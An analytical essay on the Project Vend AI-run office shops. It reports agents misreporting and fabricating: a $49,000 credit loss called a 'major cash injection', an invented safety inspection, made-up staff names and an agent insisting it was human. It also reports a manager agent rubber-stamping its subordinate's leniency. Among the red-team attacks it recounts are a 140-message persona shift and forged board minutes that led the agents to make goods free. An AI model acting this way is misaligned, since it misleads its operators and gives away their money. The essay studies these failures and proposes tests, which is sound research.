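Such a test would need many runs. If the confusion appeared in 10 per cent of runs with the false description and 2 per cent with the true one, the experimenters would need about 140 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. At a month per run, one real shop would take more than eleven years to complete a single version, so the test is better done in simulation.

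The experimenters could also examine the model's internal computations. In separate research, Anthropic had several models adopt a range of personas and recorded the numbers each model computed internally as it responded. In those numbers, the personas differed most in how closely they resembled the helpful Assistant. Tracking that resemblance through the saved history would show whether Claudius began to drift from that persona when it discovered the truth about Slack, when the complaints about unfulfilled orders arrived, or gradually over the preceding weeks.

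## Employees as customers

Nearly everyone who wrote to Claudius in phase one worked for the company that had built it. They knew that a language model ran the shop, and many knew from their jobs how such models go wrong. They shared a Slack channel, so each could see what the others had tried. They could also get free drinks from the company's fridge, and nobody they knew would lose a livelihood if the shop went bankrupt. By contrast, Andon Market, the San Francisco store that Observer profiled, is open to the public.

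Anthropic admitted that its employees were "not entirely typical customers" and that they tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. A shop's profit depends on its customers as well as its shopkeeper, so with customers like these it is hard to judge Claudius by the shop's accounts.

### Cubes, cola and the staff discount

The craze for tungsten cubes would have been very unlikely to start in a shop serving strangers. It took a joke request, colleagues who understood the joke, and an agent that Anthropic had told to feel free to stock unusual things. But customers paid real money, and someone who buys a cube as a joke pays as much as someone who wants a paperweight, so a shopkeeper who charged more than cost would have profited well. The customers' joke explains why the shop sold cubes, but the agent is to blame for selling them at a loss. Strong demand made that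 mistake more expensive because each sale below cost added to the loss.

The 25% discount for Anthropic employees was a different sort of mistake, because many real shops have such a policy and this was one of the few where it could ruin the business. A staff discount usually costs little because staff are a small share of customers. If they account for 2% of sales at full price, a 25% discount lowers revenue by 0.5%. An employee told Claudius that 99% of its customers worked for Anthropic, and at that share the same discount lowers revenue by nearly 25%. A drink that costs the shop $2.00 and normally sells for $2.50 would then sell for about $1.88, a loss of 12 cents. Claudius still deserves some blame, because it did not stick to its plan to end the discount.

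Claudius also sold Coke Zero for $3.00 next to the employee fridge, which held the same drink for free, and kept selling it after a customer pointed this out. A sensible shopkeeper would have replaced it with something the company did not provide, such as the Dutch chocolate milk that somebody had asked for. In a building without free drinks, $3.00 might have been a good price, and the same decision would have looked competent.

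Even in phase two, when the shop was doing better, its products reflected its location in Anthropic's office. According to Anthropic, the most popular custom product was a stress ball with the company's name on it. Some of the custom products made a decent profit, but probably few people outside the company would want the ball.

### Selection, novelty, observation and red teaming

These customers are unusual in four ways. They are a selected group, because only people who work in the office can easily use the shop. The shop is a novelty to them, at least for a while. They know they are part of an experiment, and some of them are deliberately trying to break it. Only some of these effects would fade with time, and a business considering such an agent would share only some of them.

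The evidence is strongest for selection. The free fridge and the taste for company merchandise don't depend on anyone's mood, and they would still affect sales after the novelty of an AI-run shop had worn off.

Customer fatigue complicates any comparison between the shop's early months and its later ones. During phase two, Anthropic noticed that its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, and later that red teaming inside the company had slowed down. After many months, an AI-run shop in the office had become "surprisingly normal", which the company thought worth studying in its own right. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs gave Lichtenberg a more flattering account, saying the shop was doing so well after six months that it had become a bit boring. Both may be right, but Anthropic also reported that staff stopped haggling largely because they had moved on to other tricks, such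 as trying to buy gold bars below the market price.

Novelty probably brought in sincere customers too. Anthropic opened its New York and London machines after employees there felt left out, which suggests that the appeal went beyond snacks. The company could have used these later openings to measure the effect, by comparing sales and trickery at a new machine with those in the same week at one that San Francisco had been using for months, both under the same agent. The offices would still have differed in other ways, but a burst of sales and trickery that faded at each new site would have been fairly convincing evidence of a novelty effect. Anthropic's published profit chart combines all the locations, so outsiders can't make the comparison.

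People may also behave differently because they know they are being studied. Social scientists call this the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago where researchers in the 1920s and 1930s came to believe that workers produced more because of the attention. In the office shop, this knowledge seems to have helped the agent some of the time. The employee who questioned the 25% discount could have used it, and the customer who mentioned the free Coke Zero was giving unpaid business advice. Andon Labs found that reminders about profit from well-meaning customers helped to offset what it called a "constant flow of exploitative customer requests". Customers of an ordinary kiosk rarely give this kind of help. If the data excluded customers who tried to trick the agent but kept those who advised it, the agent would therefore look better than it is.

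The two founders of Andon Labs disagree about how much it matters that the customers work at AI companies. In *Autonomous Organizations*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Petersson suggested that the shops in AI companies were probably less realistic than Andon Labs' own simulation, because AI researchers treated the agent as a mascot to mess with. Axel Backlund was less sure, because he thought people would try to mess with any agent they could chat with in the real world. Petersson agreed, but said that if a language model ran a machine and nobody knew, the simulation would predict the outcome better than the shops in AI labs do.

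Petersson and Backlund seem to be talking about different products. A prankster can do little with a cabinet that has fixed prices and no chat, so Petersson is probably right about that one. Backlund has the better argument for any shop where customers can negotiate in writing, which includes every shop in Project Vend. The simulation had no haggling customers. Other language models played its suppliers, but Petersson said that nobody had prompted them to be adversarial. Neither founder cited a shop whose customers did not know about the AI, however, so the effect of knowing is still a guess.

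Andon Labs' safety report does give a rough count of deliberate red teaming, several attempts at each site on most days. The average machine had taken about $2,000. If we assume it had been open for 60 working days and the average sale was $4, it made about eight sales a day, so two or three attempts at trickery would be a large part of its dealings with customers. If a few expensive cubes accounted for some of the revenue, the number of sales would be even smaller.

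In the same report, a customer asked during the agent's $1 "happy hour" to buy 1,000 credits worth $50 each for $1 apiece. The agent agreed to hand over $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Andon Labs counted this as a direct loss of $49,000. The agent later described the deal to the company as a "major cash injection". Nobody needs that much credit at a snack cabinet, so the customer was presumably testing the agent or having fun with it, and probably both.

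Persistence seems to have mattered more than cleverness. Backlund recalled that Claudius usually resisted attempts that lasted only a message or two. Exceptions included a customer who got a free bag of crisps with a story about lost food stamps, and another who claimed to be voting on behalf of 164,000 Apple employees and had all the votes counted. But he said that when someone built up a false story over ten messages or more, the agent always ended up believing it. He was speaking from memory, not from a count, though his account fits what happened when Anthropic handed the shop to a newsroom.

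### Three weeks at The Wall Street Journal

Anthropic went to the newspaper because its own staff were tiring and it wanted to test Claudius in "an adversarial environment we didn't control". It let the reporters try the setup from each phase in turn. The three-week trial began in mid-November 2025. The main account is Joanna Stern's article, which To Vima republished.

The first setup ran for about a week with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and no chief executive. While only a handful of colleagues had access, Claudius was strict. It said it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions, turned down cigarettes, and had doubts about underwear. Then Stern opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading the agent to see itself as a different character with different economic principles. It then announced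 a two-hour event at which everything would be free. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, accused it of breaking a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods, after which all the prices fell to zero.

Around the same time, Claudius approved the purchases of the PlayStation, the fish and the wine, and the newsroom gave them away. Claudius also offered to buy stun guns, pepper spray and cigarettes, and nearly obtained fresh emu eggs. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. Wilkins reports a debt of about $1,000 at the end of the whole trial, but Stern, who was there, dates her figure to before the second setup started and gives no separate loss for that setup.

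The second setup used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added a chief-executive agent named Seymour Cash. For a while, it refused price cuts and special requests. Long then returned with forged company papers. One stated that the business existed partly to bring fun to the newspaper's employees, and another recorded a board meeting that suspended the chief executive's powers and all sales for profit.

The agents did not accept the forged minutes at once. According to the messages in *The Wall Street Journal Let AI Run An Office Vending Machine*, Claudius told its boss, Seymour Cash, that the minutes looked fabricated and described them as an attempted fraud. Seymour Cash told it to accept nothing until one of four people had confirmed the meeting. The four appear to have been journalists whom the minutes named as directors, so the check relied on colleagues of the forger whom the agent knew as directors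 only from the forgery. After more discussion with Claudius, Seymour Cash accepted the coup and everything was free again. Stern does not explain why it changed its decision.

Stern called the trial a complete disaster. Logan Graham of Anthropic was delighted with it and called the reporters the most eloquent red teamers he had ever seen. He also told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the versions Anthropic offers to the public, but he did not specify which were missing, at least in her article. Protections against weapons requests might have stopped the offer of stun guns but would not have affected the price of crisps. A company that bought the public version might therefore see less of this behaviour, or about the same amount.

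The trial is a poor basis for ranking the two setups. The reporters had a week of practice before they met the second one, and the person who broke it had also done the most to break the first. Its failure therefore does not necessarily mean it was worse. Graham said that earlier models would have done far worse, but the newsroom did not test any.

The trial also appears in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, as Incident 1313, under a title stating that the agent reportedly caused financial losses at the newspaper's headquarters. The agent did cause losses, but the listing is slightly misleading because the newsroom had set out to make the agent fail, with the sponsor's approval. Counting this incident would therefore distort an estimate of how often agents fail in ordinary use.

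A later trial at Fortune went better for the agent. Lichtenberg reports that about 25 editors and reporters tried to break Andon Labs' agent Vendo before a conference in June 2026. Vendo refused to supply firearms and marijuana or to shut itself down when a staff member asked. It also rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead, which an editor had produced with Claude's help. This may reflect real progress, but the comparison is loose. In phase one Claudius had also refused sensitive orders from Anthropic staff, and the newsroom's Claudius had refused cigarettes before it offered to buy them. Lichtenberg doesn't report that anyone at Fortune kept up the pressure for 140 messages, so we don't know whether Vendo would have kept refusing.

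### A severe test and a poor forecast

There is a good case for using journalists as test customers. The newsroom's known loss was about $15 for each journalist in the channel, not counting the later return of the PlayStation, and Anthropic got three weeks of inventive attacks from people whose job is to find weak points in other people's stories. A company would struggle to hire testers of this quality so cheaply, though the newspaper bore much of the real cost by paying for its reporters' time. The weakness they found would matter almost anywhere, because one persistent customer who gets the agent to set every price to zero can do serious damage to a public shop, even if thousands of other customers are honest.

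Employees and journalists who try to trick the agent mostly want a good story. They boast about their successes in a shared channel, where the experimenters can read about them, and the newsroom even returned its most expensive prize, whereas a thief would take $20 a week and keep quiet. An agent that holds out against an office full of pranksters has therefore shown that it can resist persuasion, but it may still be helpless against patient fraud.

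The main objection to using employees as customers is that nobody can estimate from their demand what a snack machine would earn elsewhere. They have free cola, buy metal cubes and regard the shopkeeper as a running joke. Their trickery also spoils the evidence about honest trade, because the same agent handles both, and the time and context Claudius uses on an imaginary board meeting are not available for restocking. Anthropic reported that in phase two the agent got much better at dealing with good-faith customers but was still easy for adversarial ones to exploit. This is probably the most useful finding about customers in either of its reports, but Anthropic did not give separate figures for the two groups, so readers have to take the improvement in honest trade largely on trust.

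On balance the employees merit a place in any test of an agent's robustness, and very little weight in a forecast of its sales.

### Telling a joke from an order

Employees who want to buy something are hard to tell apart from those who are testing the agent. In phase one, someone offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online in the United States for $15. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. Anthropic counted this as a missed lucrative opportunity, which is right if the customer was willing to pay that much for the drink. But if an engineer was checking whether the agent could recognise a bargain, the shop may have lost nothing, because the $100 might never have arrived.

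The shop's own records could settle many such cases. With the customer database and payment links of phase two, the experimenters could check whether a person who asked for an item paid for it, at what price, and whether they bought it again. Payment is a better sign than tone, since many cube buyers were joking but still paid. Cases are doubtful when a customer wanted a price below cost, a refund for nothing, or a change to the agent's rules. Two people could label these requests from the chat logs without seeing the agent's responses, which might tempt them to call every successful request a trick. They should also publish how often they disagreed.

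The experimenters can't tell customers' motives from the logs, so a short survey would help. A week after each special request, they could privately ask the customer whether they had wanted the item, whether they would have paid full price, and whether they had been testing the agent. Customers have little reason to lie about this, and those who had tricked the agent would probably be glad to explain. A person should ask the questions, even though Claudius had a tool for making forms, because customers could play with a survey that the agent ran.

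The experimenters could also ask staff to shop normally in some weeks, chosen at random, and let them behave however they liked in the others. The difference in profit would give a rough estimate of what red teaming costs the shop, since the customers and the free fridge would be the same throughout. The estimate would be rough because some staff would ignore the request to shop normally, and because the agent might have to keep a promise in a normal week that it had made in an unrestricted one.

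### Consent and privacy

Anthropic's two reports and Andon Labs' safety report do not mention asking customers for consent, an ethics review, or how long the companies keep the chats. The companies may still have asked for consent. The staff plainly knew about the experiment, most of them seem to have enjoyed it, and anyone who disliked it could get a drink elsewhere. But they may not have known who read their messages.

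Andon Labs wrote that its network was still small enough for it to monitor almost every customer interaction by hand. The founders also told The Cognitive Revolution that they had given the agent a memory of each person it chatted with, to make it more fun to deal with. Purchases can reveal personal details. The newsroom's requests, made over a workplace chat app, included menstrual products, and Stern had fixed a camera to the top of the cabinet. Stern does not mention in her article what she told her colleagues about it.

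The companies took some care to protect people's identities in what they published. Andon Labs anonymised the examples in its safety report, and Anthropic replaced one employee's name with "staff member" in a chat excerpt, though it printed the first name of the man Claudius had mistaken for its elected chief executive. Stern named the colleagues who had tricked the agent, which is normal in journalism, and they presumably didn't mind.

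The risks to customers were small but went beyond privacy. Petersson recalled that one person became very uncomfortable while Claudius was insisting that it was human, and asked whether it was an April Fool's joke. Anthropic acknowledged that such behaviour could distress an agent's customers and co-workers. A notice on the fridge and at the top of the channel would address most of these risks if it stated who reads the messages, how long they keep them and whom to contact if the agent behaves strangely. People who would rather not chat could still buy from the checkout. The hidden shop that Petersson imagined would need more thought, because the experiment works only if customers don't know about it, so they could not agree to it in advance.

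## Management by other agents: the chief executive and the merchandise maker

In phase one, a customer who wanted a discount only had to persuade Claudius. In phase two, Anthropic and Andon Labs added a chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, to manage Claudius, and another agent, Clothius, to design merchandise. Claudius continued to sell food and drinks.

Andon Labs added another agent as chief executive to keep Claudius in check, Lukas Petersson said in Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview with the company's two founders. Claudius had the habits of a helpful assistant, so it tended to say yes when people asked for things for free. Andon Labs prompted the chief executive "super hard" to put profit first.

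Cash had a tool for setting objectives, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel that Anthropic created for the agents. In one message that Anthropic published, Cash congratulated Claudius on $408.75 of revenue and set a target of $15,000 for the quarter. Cash also said that all financial decisions needed its approval and that nothing should sell at a margin below 50%. Although finance was Cash's main job, it made a small error in the message. It gave revenue so far as $2,649.20 and the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which add up to about $64 less than the target.

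The margin rule doesn't seem to have held either. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* took the margins of the best-selling products from Anthropic's chart. The stress ball made over 40%, while hats with the shop's name lost about 50%. Anthropic wrote that it was not entirely sure why the hats sold so cheaply.

### One request, step by step

Neither company has published a complete record of an approval, but their accounts show roughly how one would have gone. Suppose a customer's $20 T-shirt arrives a week late and she asks on Slack for half her money back. Claudius can look up the order in its customer database, but under Cash's rule it may not decide on the refund alone, so it describes the case to Cash in the agents' channel. Cash reads the description, its own instructions and some of the earlier conversation, then writes back to approve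 or refuse. Claudius then tells the customer the decision.

Cash could also write to customers directly, but Anthropic does not state how much of a customer's conversation Cash read before deciding. If Cash relied on Claudius's description, its information came from an agent that tended strongly to side with customers. Axel Backlund told Latent Space that Cash was strict at first. Claudius would then reply that a customer was in a difficult situation and should have a discount, and Cash would agree to an exception. After enough of these exchanges, the two agents held the same view.

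Anthropic does not mention any software lock that stopped Claudius from acting without approval. When Claudius tried to hire a security officer, it began negotiating the wage and mentioned needing the chief executive's approval only after another employee objected that it had no authority to hire anyone. If the approval requirement was only an instruction, Claudius could overlook it as easily as any other.

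### Fewer discounts, more refunds

Anthropic reported that after Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused over 100 requests from Claudius for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many, an approval rate of roughly 89%.

A manager can have a high approval rate without being lax, because staff who expect a refusal may stop forwarding weak requests, leaving mostly good ones. The drop in discounts fits this explanation. The rise in refunds and credits fits a less favorable one, that the agents were as generous as before but gave refunds and credits in place of discounts.

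The number of discounts is also a poor measure of how much money the shop gave up. Let D, G, R and C be the dollars the shop gave up each month through discounts, giveaways, refunds and credits before Cash arrived. If the average size of each type of concession stayed the same, the new monthly total would be 0.2D + 0.5G + 3R + 2C, so the shop would save money only if 0.8D + 0.5G were larger than 2R + C. The table applies Anthropic's percentages to invented starting figures.

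| Concession | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts, $2 each | 100, costing $200 | 20, costing $40 |
| Free items, $3 each | 20, costing $60 | 10, costing $30 |
| Refunds, $20 each | 10, costing $200 | 30, costing $600 |
| Store credits, $10 each | 10, costing $100 | 20, costing $200 |
| Total | 140, costing $560 | 80, costing $870 |

In this example, the shop makes 60 fewer concessions but gives up $310 more in total. With an average discount of $8 instead of $2, the same changes would have saved it $170.

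To tell which case is closer to the truth, we would need the number and value of each kind of concession before and after, and Anthropic published neither. We would also need total sales, since a shop that sells three times as much can expect three times the refunds. The reasons for the refunds matter too, because a shop owes customers their money back when a parcel never arrives, and a good manager would approve those refunds every time.

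Anthropic suspected that the shop began to make money despite its chief executive. So much else changed at the same time that the profits can't confirm this or rule it out.

### Two copies of one model

Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, which Anthropic thinks explains why they shared so many blind spots. Cash drafted the terms of the onion contract, for example. The engineer would buy 400 pounds of onions in January, and the shop would guarantee a price of $0.65 a pound. If the market price was higher, the shop would pay the difference, and if it was lower, the engineer would. The law aside, this was a poor deal for the shop, because the printed terms include no fee for taking on the risk. Cash had orders to put profit first and should have noticed this, but it called the idea brilliant.

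A second checker is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose Claudius wrongly supports 10% of requests and Cash would wrongly approve 10%. If their mistakes were independent, 1% of requests would wrongly get past both. But language models' mistakes overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models labelling the same items, which made the panel worth about two independent judges. With that correlation, about 4.5% of requests would wrongly get past both agents. If the two always erred together, Cash would catch none of Claudius's mistakes and the figure would be 10%.

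A manager built on another company's model would probably help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models and found that models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes. But on one set of exam questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. The overlap was greater among the more accurate models, even across companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that changing the model family or the style of prompt did not remove shared errors.

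There is also some evidence that models favour other models like themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge the answers of others. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. By analogy, Cash may have found Claudius's arguments for a discount more convincing than a different model would have. The analogy is loose, because the judges in the study were marking exam answers, which don't include appeals on behalf of disappointed customers.

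Newer models still have this problem. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked coding agents, some running on models as recent as GPT-6 Astra, whether finished software was correct. The agents were right 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Outside feedback was more useful. When agents received a plain message after every failure and one chance to repair the work, the share of 20-step projects they completed rose from 51% to 59%. The equivalent in a shop would be a record that doesn't depend on any agent's opinion, such as a purchase price or a delivery receipt.

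### What the agents wrote to each other

The people running the shop sometimes woke to find that Claudius and Cash had been chatting all night. In one message that Anthropic printed, Cash wrote "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and summed up 12 hours and 47 minutes of progress, from $0 to $527 and an infinite pipeline across four continents. The shop had machines on at most two continents. Claudius called this the "absolute pinnacle of achievement" and repeated Cash's phrase back. Petersson told Latent Space that when the company grouped the agents' messages by meaning, one group was religious and existential. Backlund complained that the agents were using up tokens, the units of text that model companies charge for.

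Each agent's reply becomes part of the other's input. If each one answers a little more enthusiastically than the message it received, the enthusiasm grows with every turn, and at night no customers interrupt. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, mention this escalation as a possible explanation for Anthropic's earlier finding that when copies of Claude Opus 4 were left to talk to each other, over 90% of conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols.

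In their own experiment, Ko and Geiping had models debate social and political topics for 20 turns. When two copies of one model talked, they began much like any other pair and ended in a style typical of that model. The same thing happened when the researchers gave them neutral roles instead of opposing sides. Petersson similarly guessed that after hours of back and forth, the shop agents' context fills up with their own words, and they revert to the helpful assistants they are "deep down".

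Models from other companies also drift like this. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached a spiritual or symbolic phase within the first half of a dialogue and stayed there. Giving Cash a different model might therefore have changed the content of its spiritual messages but not stopped them.

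The drift also affected ordinary business. Andon Labs published an exchange between the agents about a customer's suggestion to stock gym membership cards. The operations agent claimed that the idea could bring in over $500 a month "with zero risk", and promised a proposal within two hours. The chief executive repeated the figure and the claim of zero risk, and called the plan an "EMPIRE TRANSFORMATION". Neither agent had yet seen a price from the gym. The chief executive made the estimate sound more certain instead of asking where it came from, as a manager should.

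The chief-executive agent's panic over slow refunds was the same kind of escalation, but the tone was alarmed and the agent was writing its reasoning to itself. From one blocked task, it concluded that payment was permanently blocked and the empire's foundation eliminated. Such escalation can affect an agent's work as well as its tone. Andon Labs warns that in extreme cases agents become so convinced of an emergency that they stop using their tools efficiently.

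Anthropic eventually curbed the nightly conversations with more aggressive prompting. A software limit would have been more dependable, such as a cap of ten messages between agents that resets when a person writes or a sale comes in.

### Obedience and separate jobs

Even so, in a deployment with two operations agents and a chief executive, Andon Labs saw no case over several months of an operations agent trying to overrule or sidestep the chief executive. This is reassuring about power struggles, but how useful obedience is depends on how good the orders are. The deployment was also an easy test of obedience if that chief executive, like Cash, granted nearly everything its subordinates asked for.

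By 2026, the agents could buy things from Amazon themselves, and Backlund described a purchase that went wrong. Cash told Claudius not to buy a certain item because Cash would do so itself. Claudius had already started the checkout and did not read the message in time, so it cheerfully reported the purchase just after Cash had told it to step away. Cash replied that this was the third time Claudius had not followed orders, and that they would have to talk about its job. Backlund's account suggests a timing problem rather than deliberate disobedience. A shared list in which an agent reserves a purchase before making it would prevent most such conflicts.

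Researchers have seen this kind of failure in other multi-agent systems. Cemri and colleagues examined more than 1,600 recorded runs in 2025 and identified 14 types of failure, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). They concluded that better models alone would not fix all of them, because some come from how the system is organised. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sorts the 14 into faults of design, misalignment between agents, and gaps in checking. The crossed order is an example of misalignment, and the onion contract is an example of a gap in checking.

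*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, goes further and argues that larger models agree with each other more and correct each other less. Andon Labs' experience is more encouraging. Backlund said that with the latest Sonnet model, Cash took on new projects such as a mystery box while Claudius handled daily requests. Claudius had also become less likely to quote prices that were too low, so it needed less supervision. This is one operator's impression, but it suggests that the arrangement improved when Cash got its own work and was no longer mainly a checker.

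Clothius had its own work from the start. Its tools let it place an image on a shirt or a ball and order the result. Anthropic credits Clothius's success partly to the clear separation of roles, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drinks. That is plausible, since merchandise requests no longer took up space in Claudius's context. But Clothius also had the better product line. The office gave away cola but not engraved tungsten, and a customer who wants the company's logo on a stress ball can't easily buy one elsewhere. Claudius might have earned much of the same profit if it had received the same design tools.

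Controlled experiments support the idea that the type of work matters. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using the same tools, prompts and computing budget. The effect of using a team ranged from an 81% improvement on a financial task that divides neatly into parts to a 70% decline on planning, where each step depends on the last. Teams did worse on tasks that needed many tools, but a central coordinator limited the spread of errors. In a shop, finding, pricing and ordering an item are dependent steps, so a manager in the middle is likely to slow them down, but a refund request is a separate decision that a second agent could usefully check.

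### A four-way test of the manager

To find out what Cash contributed, the experimenters would have to keep the shopkeeping model, tools and customers the same and change only who decides on concessions. Four arrangements would cover the main possibilities:

- No manager: Claudius decides alone.
- Same-model manager: a second copy of Claudius's model approves or refuses.
- Different-model manager: a model from another company does this job, with the same instructions.
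- Fixed written rules: ordinary software applies them. It might block any price below cost plus 20%, refund every undelivered order, and cap store credit at $10 per customer per month.

Claudius should receive the same sales targets and the same written policy in all four conditions. Otherwise the test would mix up the effect of having a manager with the effect of having targets.

The cheapest way to begin would be to take several hundred saved requests, restart each one from the customer's message, and have all four arrangements handle it. Two people who didn't know which arrangement had produced a decision would then label the concession as owed, reasonable goodwill or a mistake. They should count wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals, because a manager that refused everything would make no concessions but would leave customers without money they were owed. If one arrangement approved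 89% of requests and another 79%, about 210 separate requests for each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. Cash made at least 900 decisions, so there should be enough material.

The different-model manager needs extra care because it might do better simply by being the stronger model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had this problem in a test with 150 errors planted in code and documents. One review by the original model plus one by a different model found 57% of the errors, against 43% for two reviews by the original model. But two reviews by the different model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the different model may have helped because it was more capable, not because it was different. The study is a single-author preprint with admitted gaps in its records, so the percentages deserve little weight, but the problem is real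 even if they are wrong. The shop's experimenters could address it by testing two models, A and B, in all four pairings of shopkeeper and manager. If difference itself helps, the mixed pairs should on average beat the matched ones.

A replay of single requests would miss slow changes, such as Cash's slide from strictness to leniency, and the conversations at night. To measure these, the real shop would have to run each arrangement for several weeks, in random order, settling old promises and clearing the agents' channel before each one. The results should include the dollars conceded per $100 of sales and the fees for running the manager, including those for its conversations about transcendence.

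The fixed rules would probably do best on everyday prices, because software can compare a price with a cost and customers can't persuade it to change the result. They would do worse with unforeseen requests, but they could pass anything unusual to a person. A person, rather than the chief executive, stopped the onion contract.

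## Numbers and incident stories in the published reports

Anthropic published only approximate counts of the requests that Seymour Cash approved and refused. The published information on the shop's finances is limited to some charts, a handful of prices and a message from Cash that contains a subtraction error. Most of the remaining evidence is stories about individual incidents.

### What "net value" might mean

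Anthropic's first report has only one financial chart, which tracks Claudius's net value over phase one. The text doesn't define "net value" or give any figures for it, so readers have to estimate them from the line. The steepest fall came when Claudius bought the metal cubes.

Whether a purchase lowers net value depends on how the chart accounts for unsold stock. Suppose a shop has $1,000 in cash, buys ten cubes at $60 each and later sells them all at $45 each.

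| Treatment of unsold stock | Before | After buying | After selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it and count only cash | $1,000 | $400 | $850 |
| Count it at its purchase price | $1,000 | $1,000 | $850 |
| Count it at its expected selling price | $1,000 | $850 | $850 |

If the chart counts only cash, any large order looks like a big loss until the goods sell, even if they sell at a profit. Anthropic's caption attributes the fall to the purchase, which fits a cash-only chart or one that values stock at its expected selling price. Lewis-Kraus attributed what was probably the same fall to a fire sale, which fits a chart that values stock at its purchase price. The shop lost money on the cubes in either case, but an outsider can't tell how much of the fall was loss and how much was money spent on cubes that hadn't yet sold.

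The report also leaves out the starting balance and the number of sales. It gives few counts, one of which is that Claudius raised a price because of high demand only once, taking Sumo Citrus from $2.50 to $2.95. We would need to know which other items kept selling out to judge how often Claudius should have raised prices.

### Weekly profits and best sellers

For phase two, Anthropic charted weekly profit for all locations combined and reported that weeks with a negative profit margin were "largely eliminated". The Decoder read the chart as showing heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October. The chart ends in December, so it shows at most about 11 weeks of unbroken profit.

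A profit margin is the share of sales that remains after costs, so it depends on which costs the accountant subtracts. If a shop sells $400 of goods in a week and those goods cost it $240, its margin is 40%. Subtracting three hours of restocking at $25 an hour would reduce the margin to 21%, and another $100 in fees for running the model would turn it into a loss of about 4%. Anthropic did not state whether its weekly figures include labour, model fees, delivery or refunds. If they subtract only the cost of the goods, the shop could have shown a profit every week while losing its sponsors money. Combining the locations' figures could also hide one machine's losses if another made a profit.

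Two more graphs cover the 15 best-selling products, one showing the number sold and the other the profit margin. Margins varied widely, from the profitable stress balls to the loss-making hats. But a list of best sellers leaves out one-off special orders, which the agent had to price individually and was most likely to misprice. Anthropic also did not state the 15 products' share of total sales.

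The only phase two revenue figures in dollars come from Cash's message to Claudius. Cash reported revenue of $408.75, apparently for that day, or 208% of target, which implies a daily target of about $197. Its $15,000 goal for the third quarter was ambitious, since Andon Labs' seven machines had together sold only a little over $14,000 of goods by late August 2025.

Andon Labs labeled that $14,000 "total sales (not profits)". It gave no starting date and did not divide the total by machine or by model. If all 500 users bought something, they spent an average of about $28 each, but some may only have chatted with the agent. The company's statement that no agent had made a "meaningful profit" is more useful than the totals, but it would be true of both a shop that broke even and one that lost $1,000. The company also did not report how often its "regular intervention" took place.

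Neither company published the number of transactions or the hours of human help for any of these periods, though the checkout and a timesheet would supply these basic figures.

### The $493,345 happy hour

During a $1 happy hour at one of Andon Labs' shops, the agent reported "combined COGS of approximately $493,345" (cost of goods sold) against $40 of revenue. Nobody ever paid that sum, which is one of the largest in the reports and about 35 times what all seven machines had taken in since they opened.

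The agent was wrong to call the $493,345 "cost of goods sold", because accountants normally record that cost when the customer receives the goods, and nobody had received a Cybertruck. The figure was at most a liability on paper, an estimate of what it would cost to keep the agent's promises, and it disappeared when the agent cancelled the orders. Even the estimate is doubtful, because Andon Labs published no breakdown and the agent counted $1,000 of its own credit as new capital in the same message.

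Andon Labs' own figure of $49,000 for the loss on that credit is also hard to interpret, because it is the credit's face value. If goods cost the shop 60 cents for every dollar of their price, honouring the credit would have cost $29,400. But at happy hour prices the customer could have ordered 49,000 items at $1 each, including Cybertrucks, and there would be no sensible way to estimate the cost.

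The shop had only about $1,000 in its account, so even without human intervention it could have spent little more than that before payments started to fail. A journalist could therefore describe the same episode as a loss of half a million dollars, $49,000, $1,000 at worst, or almost nothing. The large figures show that the agent's judgement was terrible. To keep readers from mistaking them for losses, a report should list separately what the agent promised, what it ordered from suppliers, what it paid, what customers received and what somebody later reversed.

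The newsroom's reported loss is also ambiguous. Toohey (2025), in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, wrote that the agent ended more than $1,000 in the red. The agent started with $1,000, so it lost more than $2,000 if "in the red" refers to its final balance, or more than $1,000 if the phrase refers to its total loss.

### What the stories can support

One clear case is enough to prove that an agent can behave in a certain way, at least in the setup where it happened. The published cases vary a good deal in clarity.

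The invented safety inspection is among the clearest incidents because Andon Labs published the agent's reasoning as well as its reply. The agent reasoned that it could not guarantee the link was real, then added, "But it's fine." It gave an inspection date of 31 July and said that minor wear on the cabinet's hinges had been fixed. The same model, gpt-oss-20b, told Lukas Petersson that a pricing and finance team kept prices fair. When he asked for names, it made up four people, including a compliance officer called Maria Chen.

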